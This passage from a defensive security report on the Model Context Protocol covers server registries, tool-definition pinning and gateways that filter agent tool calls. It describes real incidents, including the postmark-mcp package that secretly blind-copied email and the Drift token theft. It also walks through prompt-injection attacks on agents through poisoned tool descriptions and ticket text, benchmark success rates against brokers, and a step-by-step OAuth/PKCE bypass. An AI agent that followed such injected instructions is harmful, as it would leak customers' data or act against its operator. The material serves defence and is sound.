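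Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has no built-in registry and by default lets users connect any MCP server. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* describes a file that administrators can use to fix the set of servers, and an allowlist for companies that want to leave users some choice. Users can extend the allowlist in their own settings unless the administrator turns on a second option.

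The strength of all these rules depends on what the client compares.

| What the client compares | What can still get through |
|---|---|
| The server's name | Any program to which the user gives that name |
| The package's name | Every later version of the package |
| The exact start command | A later version, unless the command specifies one |
| The address | Whatever the operator now runs at that address |

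### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Postmark, a service for sending email, keeps the code of its MCP server in a public repository. Someone else copied that code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its server on npm.

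Koi counted 15 harmless versions. In version 1.0.16, the developer added one line that blind-copied every email to his own address. The agent's calls looked normal because the server added the address after receiving them.

The scale of the damage is uncertain, and Koi's estimate is a guess. Koi put downloads at 1,500 a week, assumed that a fifth of them were in use, and estimated that about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were affected. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and that it had 1,643 downloads in total. Koi's weekly figure is therefore close to the total for the package's entire history.

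A company that accepted email servers only from Postmark's own domain would have rejected the package, because its developer couldn't have proved control of that domain. The registry's ownership check would still have let him list it under his own GitHub name, because he did own the package and the entry would have been accurate. Protection would then have depended on someone noticing that the namespace wasn't Postmark's.

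Approving individual versions would also have worked, at least for a while. Amp's rule would have let the update through, but a client limited to version 1.0.15 would have refused it until someone approved the new version. A reviewer comparing the two versions would have had only one new line to examine.

Reports came too late to protect people who had already installed the package. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, appeared on 26 September. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed on people's computers could keep sending him emails. A client that checks the company's list each time it starts a server could have stopped those copies once an administrator had removed the package from the list.

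### The flaw in Smithery's hosting

Smithery's registry, unlike the official one, also builds and hosts servers. A developer submits a repository with the server's code and a file of build settings, and Smithery's machines turn it into a running server. Researchers at GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, noticed that this gave every contributor some control over what those machines did.

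They exploited it with path traversal, supplying a file path that leads outside the permitted folder. Their first build listed the files in the build machine's home directory. With a second build, they read one of those files and found an access token for fly.io, the cloud service where Smithery hosted its servers. SC Media reports that the token controlled more than 3,000 applications, most of them MCP servers. GitGuardian told Smithery on 13 June 2025, and by 15 June Smithery had replaced the token and fixed the flaw. There is no sign that anyone else had used it.

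An attacker with that token could have changed the code behind thousands of addresses at once, and could then presumably have collected whatever users sent to those servers, including passwords and tokens for other services. Each server's publisher, address and registry entry would have stayed the same.

No check by a user or a client would reliably have caught this. Smithery could have rejected paths that lead out of the repository, or kept valuable credentials off the build machines. Applying the principle of least privilege to the registry itself, with a token that covered only one application, would have limited the damage. The official registry avoids this flaw because it builds and hosts nothing, but its entries can point to servers on a host that has the same flaw.

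| Check | Would it have caught postmark-mcp? | Would it have caught an attack through Smithery? |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only the named company's own domain | Yes, from the first version | No, the publishers were genuine |
| Approve each version separately | Yes, if the reviewer read the new code | No, an attacker could change the code without a new version |
| Compare a hash of the package | Yes | No, the client doesn't download a remote server's code |
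| Compare a hash of the tool definitions | No | Only if the attacker changed a definition |
| Keep broad credentials off build machines | No | Yes, the token would not have been there to steal |

### Pinning a tool's definition

The fourth row refers to pinning, the defence against rug pulls. When an administrator approves a server, the client or the private registry puts each tool's definition into a canonical form, as A2A does with Agent Cards, and stores a hash:

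*h* = SHA-256(canonical form of name, description and input format)

At each later connection, the client has to refuse any tool whose hash has changed or that has no stored hash. Otherwise, the server could leave the approved tools unchanged and add a poisoned one.

Pinning would have stopped the WhatsApp attack, which relied on a changed description. It would not have detected the change to postmark-mcp, because the developer changed the server's code and, according to Koi, nothing else, so the hashes of the definitions would have stayed the same. A hash of the whole package, like the one for MCPB files, also covers the code but works only for software the client downloads. For a remote server, the client can pin only the definitions and has to trust the operator for the rest.

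Pinning also does not detect a description that was poisoned from the start, or instructions in the data a tool returns, as in the GitHub case.

The hash changes even when someone only corrects a typo. An administrator who has to approve harmless edits every week will probably stop reading them. Showing her only the words that changed would help.

### Who vouches for an agent

Registries of agents face a harder problem than registries of tools, because two companies that don't know each other may want their agents to work together. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, describe and compare how five designs work but don't measure any of them. Several of the authors are also building two of the designs, NANDA and AGNTCY. The paper is out of date in places; for example, it treats A2A's cards as unsigned, although A2A now supports signatures.

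In a central design such as the MCP Registry, everyone relies on one operator to check names. This is simple, and a caller needs to know only one address, but a mistake or break-in at the operator affects everyone.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, announced in May 2025, is a company-run directory of agents. Agents that an organisation builds with Microsoft's Copilot Studio or Azure AI Foundry appear in it automatically, and administrators manage them with the same tools as staff accounts. The directory is part of the system that issues access tokens, so it is better placed than a plain catalogue to revoke access. The announcement listed least-privilege tokens and links between organisations' directories as future features. Without those links, the support assistant's company can use the directory to manage its own agents but can learn little from it about the courier's.

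NANDA, a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distributes trust among many parties. For each agent, its index contains only a signed record of at most 120 bytes, which gives the location of the agent's details. If the courier's claims agent were in the index, the assistant would look up its record and then fetch the details from that location.

1. It looks up the claims agent in the index and checks the signature on the record.
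2. It follows the address in the record to a longer document, called AgentFacts, which lists the agent's skills, addresses and login methods. Authorities that the two sides trust have signed the claims in it.

An outside issuer therefore vouches for the courier's agent, whereas in an A2A card the courier does so itself. The credentials can expire within five minutes, and a caller can check whether the issuer has revoked them. The document can also be hosted at a second, more private address, so that fewer people learn who is asking about whom. But the assistant's company has to decide which issuers to trust, because a signature from an unknown issuer is worth no more than the courier's own.

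AGNTCY's directory, to which engineers at Cisco contribute, is also distributed. It identifies each record by the hash of its content, so a caller can fetch the record from any machine and check that nobody has altered it. The Agent Name Service, another proposal from 2025, is modeled on DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses. It would tie an agent's name to a certificate, much as is done for websites, so a caller would have to trust whoever issued the certificate.

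| System | Trust model | Whom the caller has to trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Central | The registry's operator, for names | Running as a preview |
| Entra Agent ID | Company-run | The organisation and Microsoft | Commercial product, announced in May 2025 |
| NANDA | Distributed | The issuers of the signed claims | Its developers were setting up the index in 2025 |
| AGNTCY directory | Distributed | The signer of each record | Specified, with a link to NANDA planned |
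| Agent Name Service | Hierarchical, like DNS | The issuers of certificates | Began as a proposal in 2025 |

Singh and colleagues argue that distributed designs will last longer because central ones create single points of failure and tie users to one supplier. That may be right for an open network of agents, but a company that wants to control its own staff's tools needs a central design, with one list and one administrator who can remove servers from it.

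### SMCP: no registration, no calls

The registries described so far are optional. MCP works without the MCP Registry, and a list is binding only if the client's settings make it so. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extended version of MCP in which registration is required to take part. Its trusted component registry covers agents, servers, users, models and datasets.

For the support assistant, the procedure would be as follows.

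1. The company applies to register the assistant. It submits a description of what the assistant does and where its limits are, along with hashes of its code or model and of the software it depends on.
2. The registration service assesses the risk, checks the evidence and stores it as a baseline. It then assigns the assistant a 32-character identity code, which includes the type of component, the registering organisation and the year.
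3. A separate service issues a digital credential with the code, the permitted capabilities and a public key.
4. When the assistant contacts the ticket server, each verifies the other's credential before they open a session. Every later request carries or refers to the identities from that check.

The company has to update the registration when the assistant's code, abilities or surroundings change significantly. If the assistant misbehaves or someone steals its credential, the registry can lock its account.

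This closes the easiest way around a private registry. Renaming a program in a settings file would achieve nothing, because the program would have no credential to present. It's less clear that SMCP would have caught postmark-mcp. Hou and colleagues list code hashes among the data for registering an agent, but for a tool server they list its operator, capabilities and data sensitivity, and require an update when one of these changes. The new line in version 1.0.16 changed none of them. A registry that also stored hashes of server code might have caught the change if something on the user's machine had compared them with the running code.

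Hou and colleagues support the design with worked examples and a list matching controls to threats, but its effect on real attacks has not been measured. The design would also take a lot of work to run, because someone has to examine every agent, server, model and dataset before its first use and again after each significant change. Two companies that want to connect their agents must also agree on a registration authority, and an attacker who takes over that authority can issue valid credentials to anything.

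## From late 2025: brokers between agents and tools

A registry lets a company control which servers the support assistant connects to, but not which calls it makes to them. To control the calls, the company can place a broker between its agents and their tools. The agents connect only to the broker, which checks each call and forwards the permitted ones. Vendors usually call such a broker a gateway.

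*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends sending all MCP traffic through one centrally managed gateway, so that the same rules apply whichever agent or server an employee uses. In zero trust terms, the gateway is a policy enforcement point that can allow or deny each tool call separately.

### 1,000 connections or 65

Suppose a company has 40 agents and 25 MCP servers. If every agent connects directly to every server, there are 40 × 25 = 1,000 connections, compared with 40 + 25 = 65 if all the agents and servers connect through one broker. The 1,000 is an upper limit, since few agents need every server.

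Every direct connection between an agent and a tool needs an address, a credential and some form of logging. If the ticket server moves, someone may have to change the settings of 40 agents. With a broker, they change only the broker's settings. A broker also lets an administrator cut off a misbehaving agent in one place instead of 25, and an investigator read one log instead of piecing together many.

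A broker doesn't change the number of permissions. Somebody still has to decide which of the 40 agents may use which of the 25 servers, and if each server has ten tools, there are 10,000 combinations of agent and tool. The broker makes this easier only because an administrator can write rules for whole groups and keep them in one place.

The broker also concentrates risk. An attacker who takes it over may get the access of every agent that uses it, rather than the one agent's access to one server that he would get from a direct connection.

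### One call, step by step

Suppose the support assistant has read the ticket about the broken parcel and is about to answer the customer. With a broker that makes every check, the tool call would go as follows.

1. The assistant connects to the broker and presents the employee's access token. The broker checks who issued the token, whether it has expired and whether it is valid at the broker.
2. The assistant asks which tools are available. The broker has already collected the definitions from the ticket, customer-database and mail servers, and returns only those that this caller may use.
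3. The model chooses *send_email* and writes the recipient's address and the text. The broker compares the tool and its arguments with the company's policy.
4. If the policy permits the call, the broker obtains a narrower token that only the mail server should accept.
5. The broker forwards the call with the new token in place of the old one.
6. The mail server returns a result. The broker can inspect it and remove personal data before the model reads it.
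7. The broker records the caller, the tool and the decision. It should record refusals too, because a series of them may be the first sign of an attack.

Steps 2 and 3 each cover a gap in the other. Hiding a tool doesn't prevent a call to it, since an attacker's text can supply the tool's name. Checking calls without hiding tools leaves the descriptions of forbidden tools in the model's input, where a poisoned description can influence how the model uses the permitted tools.

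### Red Hat's MCP gateway

In December 2025, the software company Red Hat explained how its MCP gateway filters tools and narrows tokens. The gateway is built on Envoy, an open-source program that routes network traffic. The product's documentation, *MCP gateway*, describes three components. A controller tracks the servers that administrators have registered. An aggregator connects to those servers and merges their tools into one list. (Red Hat calls the aggregator the MCP broker, although the whole gateway is a broker in the usual sense.) A router determines which server should receive each call.

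Two servers may offer tools with the same name, so an administrator can give each server a prefix, such as *tickets_*, which the gateway adds to the names of all that server's tools. She can also divide the combined list into smaller groups of tools for particular purposes, which Red Hat calls virtual servers.

To filter the list, the gateway needs to know who may use what. In Red Hat's example, this information is in Keycloak, an identity provider. Each MCP server has an entry there, and each of its tools is a role that an administrator can assign to an employee. Keycloak writes her roles into her access token. When the assistant asks for the tool list, an authorization component checks the token and copies the roles into a signed document that is valid for five minutes. For an employee who uses the support assistant, it might contain:

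```json
{"tickets.internal": ["read_ticket"],
 "customers.internal": ["lookup_customer"],
 "mail.internal": ["send_email"]}
```

The authorization component attaches the document to the request as a header. The aggregator verifies the signature and returns only the listed tools. Without the signature, anyone who could send requests to the aggregator could write a longer list into the header.

The employee's token is valid at all three servers, so a malicious server that received it could present it at the other two. The gateway prevents this with token exchange under RFC 8693, the method that can also narrow permissions between agents. When the assistant calls *send_email*, the router copies the tool's name from the message into a header that the policy software can read. (Later MCP rules added routing headers for this purpose.) The gateway then sends the employee's token to Keycloak and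 asks for one whose audience is the mail server. The relevant fields before and after might be:

```json
{"sub": "employee-117",
 "aud": ["tickets.internal", "customers.internal", "mail.internal"]}
```

```json
{"sub": "employee-117",
 "aud": "mail.internal",
 "resource_access": {"mail.internal": {"roles": ["send_email"]}}}
```

Before forwarding the call, the gateway checks that the new token names the mail server as its only audience and that *send_email* is among the employee's roles there. If the exchange produces no token, Red Hat's sample policy falls back to the original token, which the audience check then rejects because it lists several servers.

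Some servers don't accept OAuth tokens. In Red Hat's example, GitHub's server requires a personal access token, a long-lived key tied to one user's account, and a weather service requires an API key. The company keeps these keys in HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing secrets. The gateway first checks Vault for a key stored under the employee's name and the server's address, and uses token exchange only if it finds none. Neither the employee nor her agent sees the keys.

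The new token is narrower than the old one, but it still covers every tool the employee may use on that server. The sample policy checks the tool's name but not its arguments. The roles belong to the employee, and Red Hat's example has no separate limit for the assistant, so an assistant she starts can use every tool she can.

Red Hat does not recommend the gateway for production use. *RHBA-2026:28963* (2026), Red Hat's update notice of 24 June, still labels the software a technology preview.

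### agentgateway and AgentCore

The open-source broker agentgateway, a project of the Agentic AI Foundation, needs less machinery for filtering. Administrators write its rules in the Common Expression Language, a small language for conditions. This one, adapted from agentgateway's *MCP authorization*, lets one employee look up customers:

```
jwt.sub == "employee-117" && mcp.tool.name == "lookup_customer"
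```

Agentgateway applies the same rule to tool calls and the tool list, so it automatically hides any tool the caller may not use. Learn Cloud Native (2026) tested this with a demonstration server that offers many tools. When the rule allowed only the tool *echo*, the client saw only *echo*, and calls to it still worked.

Agentgateway can also obtain tokens from another company's authorization server. Posta, Pathan and Kobler explain in *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth* that this means developers don't have to write the token exchange into each agent.

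Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a broker as part of its AgentCore platform. AgentCore's policy feature became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Its rules are written in Cedar, a policy language AWS developed, and can refer to a call's arguments as well as its tool and caller. The broker refuses any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any that permit it.

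Cedar rules can't look anything up, so AgentCore uses interceptors for that. These are short programs that the customer writes and the broker runs before or after a call. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a copy of an AWS article, uses an insurance company as its example. An interceptor looks up which region an employee works in and adds it to the call. A Cedar rule then lets employees in the European Union see summaries but not individual claims.

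| | Red Hat's MCP gateway | agentgateway | AgentCore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sample rules examine | The employee's roles and the tool | The contents of the token and the tool | The contents of the token, the tool and its arguments |
| How the broker gets a token for the target server | Token exchange, or a stored key | Token exchange, including with other companies | The customer's own code can obtain one |
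| Status | Technology preview | Open-source project | Commercial product |

### A rule for email

One useful rule for the company would be: *the support assistant may send email only to the customer named in the open ticket*. In Cedar, it might look like this:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"mail___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway_arn>"
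) when {
  principal.hasTag("client_id") &&
  principal.getTag("client_id") == "support-assistant" &&
  context.input.to == context.input.ticket_customer
};
```

The first three lines inside *permit* identify the caller's type, the tool and the broker. The conditions require that the token was issued to the support assistant and that the recipient's address matches the address of the ticket's customer.

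The last condition is harder to enforce. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a rule can use only the caller's details and the tool's declared inputs, and an ordinary email tool has no input for the customer in the open ticket. The company therefore has to declare an extra field, *ticket_customer*, and write an interceptor that fills it with the customer's address from the ticket system. AgentCore runs the interceptor before it evaluates the rule, so the rule can use the address.

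The interceptor must overwrite anything the model has put in that field. Otherwise, an injected instruction could make the model write the attacker's address in both places, and the two would match. The interceptor also can't rely on the model to identify the open ticket. The assistant's application could supply the ticket number in a header, which the model doesn't write.

| Attempted email | Decision |
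|---|---|
| A reply to the customer who wrote the ticket | Permitted |
| Another customer's record, to an address given in the ticket's text | Refused, because the address differs |
| Another customer's record, to the customer who wrote the ticket | Permitted |
| A reply to the right customer, with the attacker in a separate copy field | Permitted, unless the rule covers that field too |
| A reply to which the mail server secretly adds a copy | Permitted, because the server adds it after the broker's check |

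The third row is the most serious, since the attacker may be a customer. The company needs a second rule that lets the assistant look up only the ticket author's record. The last row describes postmark-mcp, which no rule at the broker would have caught.

The rule's effect also depends on the company's other rules. If a general rule already permits every call, this one restricts nothing, and the company has to write it as a *forbid* rule with an exception for the right address. AWS recommends first running the broker in a trial mode that records its decisions without blocking any calls, so that an administrator can find such mistakes.

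AgentCore can generate Cedar policies from plain-English descriptions, but someone still has to check that each policy matches its description. AWS's own *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a sample rule as allowing refunds of $500 or less, but the rule's condition is *amount < 500*, which excludes a refund of exactly $500.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

A broker that stores credentials for many services is an attractive target. In August 2025, an attacker used tokens held by Drift, an AI website chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, to take data from a large number of companies. Many Drift customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Like a broker, Drift stored the OAuth tokens for those connections.

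Between March and June 2025, the attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded material from several repositories, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. He then entered Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that he used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. He searched the data for further credentials, including passwords and keys to cloud services. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

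The attacker had stolen bearer tokens, so he didn't need to find a flaw in Salesforce or trick Drift's language model. Salesloft says that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of network addresses, yet the attacker connected mostly through Tor, a network that hides where its users are. A Salesforce customer that accepted Drift's token only from Drift's own addresses would have blocked those connections. Short token lifetimes alone would have helped less, because he had also stolen refresh tokens.

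On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens itself by replacing the keys it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke each key at the service that issued it.

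Drift was an application, not a broker, but the case suggests that brokers should avoid storing lasting tokens. With token exchange, Red Hat's gateway doesn't need to keep one for each employee and server. It keeps one secret that identifies it to Keycloak, and each exchange also requires the employee's current token. An attacker who copied only the gateway's secret could not impersonate the employee at the mail server. The attacker would also have to steal her token, or stay inside the gateway until her assistant sent it.

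The keys in Vault have less protection. Red Hat's sample policy reads them all with a single Vault credential, whichever employee is calling. Anyone who obtained that credential could presumably read every employee's GitHub key without waiting for any of them to log in. Vault records each access, which would help an investigator. A company can reduce the damage by storing in Vault only the keys it can't replace with exchanged tokens, and by giving each key as few permissions as the service allows.

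Assistants that run overnight are harder to protect this way because no employee is present to supply a current token. Either the assistant or the broker has to store a credential that works when the employee is away.

### If the broker fails or slows down

When a broker stops, every agent that depends on it stops too. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* lists this single point of failure among the drawbacks of the design, along with added delay and more complicated operation. The usual remedy is to run several copies. Red Hat's gateway can do this because its copies share a store of session data, which lets one copy take over a conversation from another. Running copies doesn't protect against a mistaken rule, because the rule takes effect on all of them.

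A company could let its agents connect directly to their tools while the broker is down, but then an attacker could bypass the broker's checks by crashing it. For the support assistant, letting tickets wait is probably better.

The figures for delay come from vendors and from developers who measured their own software. AWS says evaluating a Cedar rule takes less than a millisecond, not counting any interceptors. An interceptor takes additional time to start and run, and one that looks up a ticket also has to wait for the ticket system.

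*Cartograph* (2026) compares calls through its developers' own gateway with direct calls to the same local server. Over ten trials, the gateway added about 5 milliseconds, or 0.8%. The percentage is low partly because every call, direct or not, included about 400 milliseconds to start the server and another 250 to open the MCP connection. If the server were already running, the same 5 milliseconds would be a larger share of a much shorter call.

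*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a load test of a gateway that, like Red Hat's, is built on Envoy. It handles requests to language models rather than tool calls, but it also authenticates callers and supplies credentials. Its developers simulated 1,000 and then 2,000 users, with an artificial model service that always replied in 110 milliseconds. With four copies of the gateway running, the delay it added at 2,000 users was within 1 millisecond of the delay it added at 1,000.

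There seem to be no independent measurements of the delay that tool brokers add. In *GatewayBench*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven brokers that none of them had built, including agentgateway and AgentCore but not Red Hat's gateway. Calls through the brokers that show the full tool list took about 0.6 seconds each. The researchers didn't make the same calls without a broker, so the results don't show how much of that time the brokers added.

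Their results do show that a long tool list can add far more than a few milliseconds to a task. With the model GPT-5.4, tasks took 20.8 seconds on average when these brokers showed only the relevant tools. After the researchers added 1,500 irrelevant ones, the average rose to 64.1 seconds, because the model had to process every definition at every turn. A broker that removes forbidden tools from a long list may therefore save more time than it takes.

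### Servers that bypass the broker

A broker can check only the traffic that reaches it. If an employee runs a local MCP server over stdio, the messages between her client and the server don't pass through the company's network. The allowlists described in the previous section can stop the client from starting the server if the client enforces them.

Alternatively, the broker can start the server itself. A configuration in agentgateway's documentation does this with a stdio server and applies the same rules to it as to a remote one. The server then runs on the broker's machine, which works for a tool that only queries an online service but not for one that has to read files on the employee's laptop. The company could install a broker on every laptop, but an employee who controls her laptop could probably switch it off.

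Remote servers are easier to protect, because the company can enforce the rule on the server side. It can set up the customer-database server to accept connections only from the broker, and have its login server issue database tokens only to the broker. An agent that tries to connect directly is then refused, even if an employee has pasted the right address into its settings. The same restrictions apply to programming agents that can run commands, which might otherwise contact a service without using MCP.

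### Text that passes the checks

The email rule restricts whom the assistant writes to, but the broker can't reliably determine why the assistant is writing or whether the text is appropriate. A message to the right customer might promise a refund because the ticket contained an injected instruction to offer one. The broker has little to distinguish that message from one promising a refund that an employee intended.

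Zheng and colleagues measured how often attacks get through brokers. They used 150 ordinary tasks in customer management, finance and travel, 150 tasks in which the user's prompt contained the attack, and 150 indirect attacks. Of the indirect attacks, 102 placed malicious text in the tools and 48 placed it in the data that the agent's environment returned. Software checked the final state of each simulated system to see whether the attack had succeeded.

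Four of the brokers give the model the full tool list at the start. The other three provide ways to search or browse for tools, so the model sees only the definitions that it retrieves. The results for GPT-5.4, with no irrelevant tools added, were:

| Broker | How it shows tools | Ordinary tasks completed | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore | Full list | 85.3% | 48.7% |
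| agentgateway | Full list | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| LiteLLM | Full list | 87.3% | 46.7% |
| Lunar MCPX | Full list | 89.3% | 47.3% |
| Enkrypt | On request | 86.7% | 38.0% |
| Strata | On request | 82.0% | 33.3% |
| Bifrost | On request | 86.7% | 21.3% |

Each figure comes from a single run of 150 tasks, so chance could move it by about eight percentage points either way. The differences among the four brokers that show the full list could therefore be chance, but Bifrost's lead over them is too large for that. Bifrost owes part of its lead to accident, because it shortens tool descriptions to save space and often cuts off the attacker's text before the model sees it. An attacker who knew this could try to put the instructions in the part that Bifrost keeps.

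The difference between the two designs came almost entirely from malicious text in tools. About 54% of those attacks succeeded when the model saw the full list of tools, and 31% when it retrieved tools on request. For malicious text in returned data, the success rates differed by no more than about three percentage points, however many irrelevant tools the researchers added. Limiting which tools the model sees can keep a poisoned description away from it, but doesn't block an instruction injected into a ticket, because the ticket arrives through a tool the model is supposed to use.

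Some of the attack success rates were low only because the agent was failing in general. With the older GPT-5.1 and one of the two agent frameworks tested, attacks through Enkrypt succeeded 11.3% of the time, but the agent completed just 23.3% of its ordinary tasks. It repeatedly skipped the steps for finding tools and called tools that didn't exist.

Zheng and colleagues left the brokers at their default settings, so these rates don't show what a company's own rules would have blocked. A rule restricting recipients might have stopped many of the attacks that relied on sending data to a stranger. They also didn't test any agents without a broker for comparison.

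A broker can also inspect tool results before they reach the model, and AgentCore can do this with its interceptors. But such a filter will miss some injected instructions, as did the scanners tested on tool descriptions. A broker can be much stricter about actions than about text, as long as it has the information its rules require. The email rule requires only the customer's address. A rule against sending out anything the assistant read in another customer's record would also require the source of each part of the message, which several research systems try to track.

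## Late 2025 to 2026: scans of deployed servers and government guidance

Researchers ran most of the attack tests and broker trials in the previous sections on systems they had set up themselves, so the results don't show how well people protect servers in everyday use. Several security companies and academics have tried to measure that. Their headline figures vary widely, mainly because they looked for servers in different places and asked different questions about them. Many of the researchers work for companies that sell protection against the problems they report.

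### Credentials in 5,205 code repositories

Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, describes a study by Astrix, a security company that sells tools for managing programs' credentials. Astrix's researchers found 5,205 GitHub repositories that appeared to contain MCP servers. They had a language model classify each repository's README, the file in which a developer explains how to install and use the software. About 88% of the servers seemed to need a credential. About 53% used an API key or a personal access token, and 8.5% used OAuth.

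These figures cover the credentials a server uses to access the service behind it, such as the customer-database server's login to its database, so the 8.5% is not the share of servers that require OAuth from their clients. Among servers that used API keys, 79% read the key from an environment variable, a setting the operating system passes to a program when it starts.

Skverer himself doubts some of the numbers, because he thinks the language model probably misclassified some servers on the yes-or-no question about credentials. The model also failed to identify the type of credential for 26% of the servers. About 30% of the downloaded repositories did not contain real servers, so the percentages probably describe around 3,600 servers rather than 5,200. Popular projects are overrepresented because GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search and the researchers sorted them by popularity.

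The share of repositories that use OAuth may also differ from the share of running systems that use it. If 10 of 100 repositories use OAuth and each runs in 500 places, while the other 90 each run in 5, then OAuth appears in 10% of the repositories but in 5,000 of 5,450 running copies, or 92%. The share of running copies could just as easily be lower than the share of repositories. Whoever runs a copy can also change its settings or put a broker in front of it, and a company's private servers may have no public repository.

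### How many servers answer strangers

Researchers have to contact running servers to study them. *Exposing the Unseen* (Goldberg) reports that the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers using Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Shodan and a similar search engine, FOFA, to collect 28,715 candidates, then kept those that answered as MCP servers. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) took 179 addresses from the official MCP Registry and Smithery, and 76 of them were reachable.

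| Study | Servers checked | Listed their tools without a login |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | 3,233 (41%) |
| Sohail | 76 | 7 (9%) |

Knostic's 100% follows partly from its method. The researchers looked for servers that answered a first message sent without credentials, and a server that requires a login may refuse that message. They then checked only 119 of the 1,862 by hand, so the result doesn't establish that the other 1,743 were open. (SiliconANGLE's report on a later count, by the security company Bitsight, puts the number of exposed servers without authorization at roughly 1,000 in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).)

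The low figure in Sohail's study comes mostly from Smithery, which puts a shared login in front of the servers it hosts. Of the 56 reachable servers there, 53 required a login and none was open, whereas 7 of the 20 servers from the official registry were open. This suggests a hosting company's default settings can protect servers whose developers never thought about access control. The sample is small, though, and developers who care about security may be more likely to choose such a host. Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the official registry's opening that September.

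Zhou and colleagues' 41% is probably the most useful of the three figures, because their sample is large and includes servers that require a login. Another 30% used OAuth, and 29% used fixed tokens or API keys. Two researchers reviewed 100 of the servers by hand and found that only one wasn't an MCP server. But the search engines can miss servers behind firewalls or content delivery networks, and no internet scan can find a local server that communicates over stdio. The support assistant's three servers, on the company's internal network, would not appear in any of these counts.

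Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations, but one belonged to a company that had meant it for internal use. Anyone who connected to it could search more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home addresses.

### What exposed servers appear to offer

In a larger scan, described in *MCP Servers on the Internet*, the internet-scanning company Censys counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Scanning had started only on 24 April, so much of the increase probably reflects better coverage rather than new servers. Of the services counted on 28 April, 1,056 had tools for querying databases, 687 had tools for controlling a computer, and about 90 had a tool with a name like *run_command*.

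Censys sorted the services by their tools' names and never ran the tools, so a tool called *run_command* may do nothing or may require a password when used. Censys thinks one server, named *prod-corp-mcp-server*, was most likely a decoy for attackers or a test, though it appeared to publish a company's database settings and API keys. About 43% of the services had exactly the same set of tools as at least one other service, so one developer's decision can be counted hundreds of times in the totals.

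In the table of protocol versions, about 89% of the services reported the March 2025 version, which Censys wrongly describes as the latest. An MCP server normally answers with the version a client asks for if it supports that version, so the figure may mostly reflect what Censys's scanner requested.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, went further by testing how servers behaved. Working independently, he gathered addresses from eleven sources in July 2026, confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them with his own software. He found 68 flaws serious enough to report. Of the tested servers, 91.8% had no OAuth login, but some of those may use API keys instead. The share without OAuth was 70% in Zhou and colleagues' larger sample.

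A list of exposed servers goes out of date within days. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in his third run, 41.6% had disappeared by the fourth, about three days later. He attributes this to developers who publish servers without a security review, but a server can also disappear because its host is briefly down or its owner has finished a test.

Scanning also becomes harder as more servers require a login. Sohail could list the tools of only seven servers, and an automated scanner found nothing malicious in any of them. Logins, such as those on Smithery, block people who want to inspect a server's tools before connecting, so a broker's operator may need an account to check the tool descriptions for injected instructions.

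### Logins that skip their own checks

Zhou and colleagues tested the login process of 119 servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. The 119 were not a random sample of the 2,428 servers with OAuth. The researchers started with the 1,118 that advertised automatic client registration, because they couldn't register by hand with each of the others. They then removed duplicates, servers that didn't work and 316 that restricted access to a company's own users. Those 316 may well have been better protected than the rest.

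The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, was that automatic registration let anyone register a client with any address for receiving login codes. An attacker can exploit this with a login link, much as in the attack on MCP proxies, except that the victim has to approve the request herself. The consent page could warn her, but on 72 servers it didn't show where the code would go.

The other widespread flaw concerned PKCE, which ties a login code to a secret known only to the client that started the login. On 81 servers, the login server accepted requests that omitted PKCE or used a weaker form of it. Zhou and colleagues combined this flaw with a second one on a document-editing server.

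1. The attacker takes an ordinary login link, replaces the address for the code with his own and deletes the hash of the secret.
2. The victim clicks the link, logs in and approves.
3. The login server accepts the changed address and issues a code. Without a hash, it has nothing to compare with a secret later.
4. The attacker exchanges the code for a token, without needing any secret.

The login server should have refused an address the client hadn't registered and a request without a hash. Either check would have stopped the attacker. The client can't make up for missing checks by using PKCE correctly, because the attacker changes the link before the victim's login begins. The support assistant's company should therefore test whether its login server rejects such requests, as well as whether the assistant sends good ones.

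The researchers confirmed the full attacks only in controlled environments and did not take over real accounts. They reported the flaws to the vendors, and nine of the flaws received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

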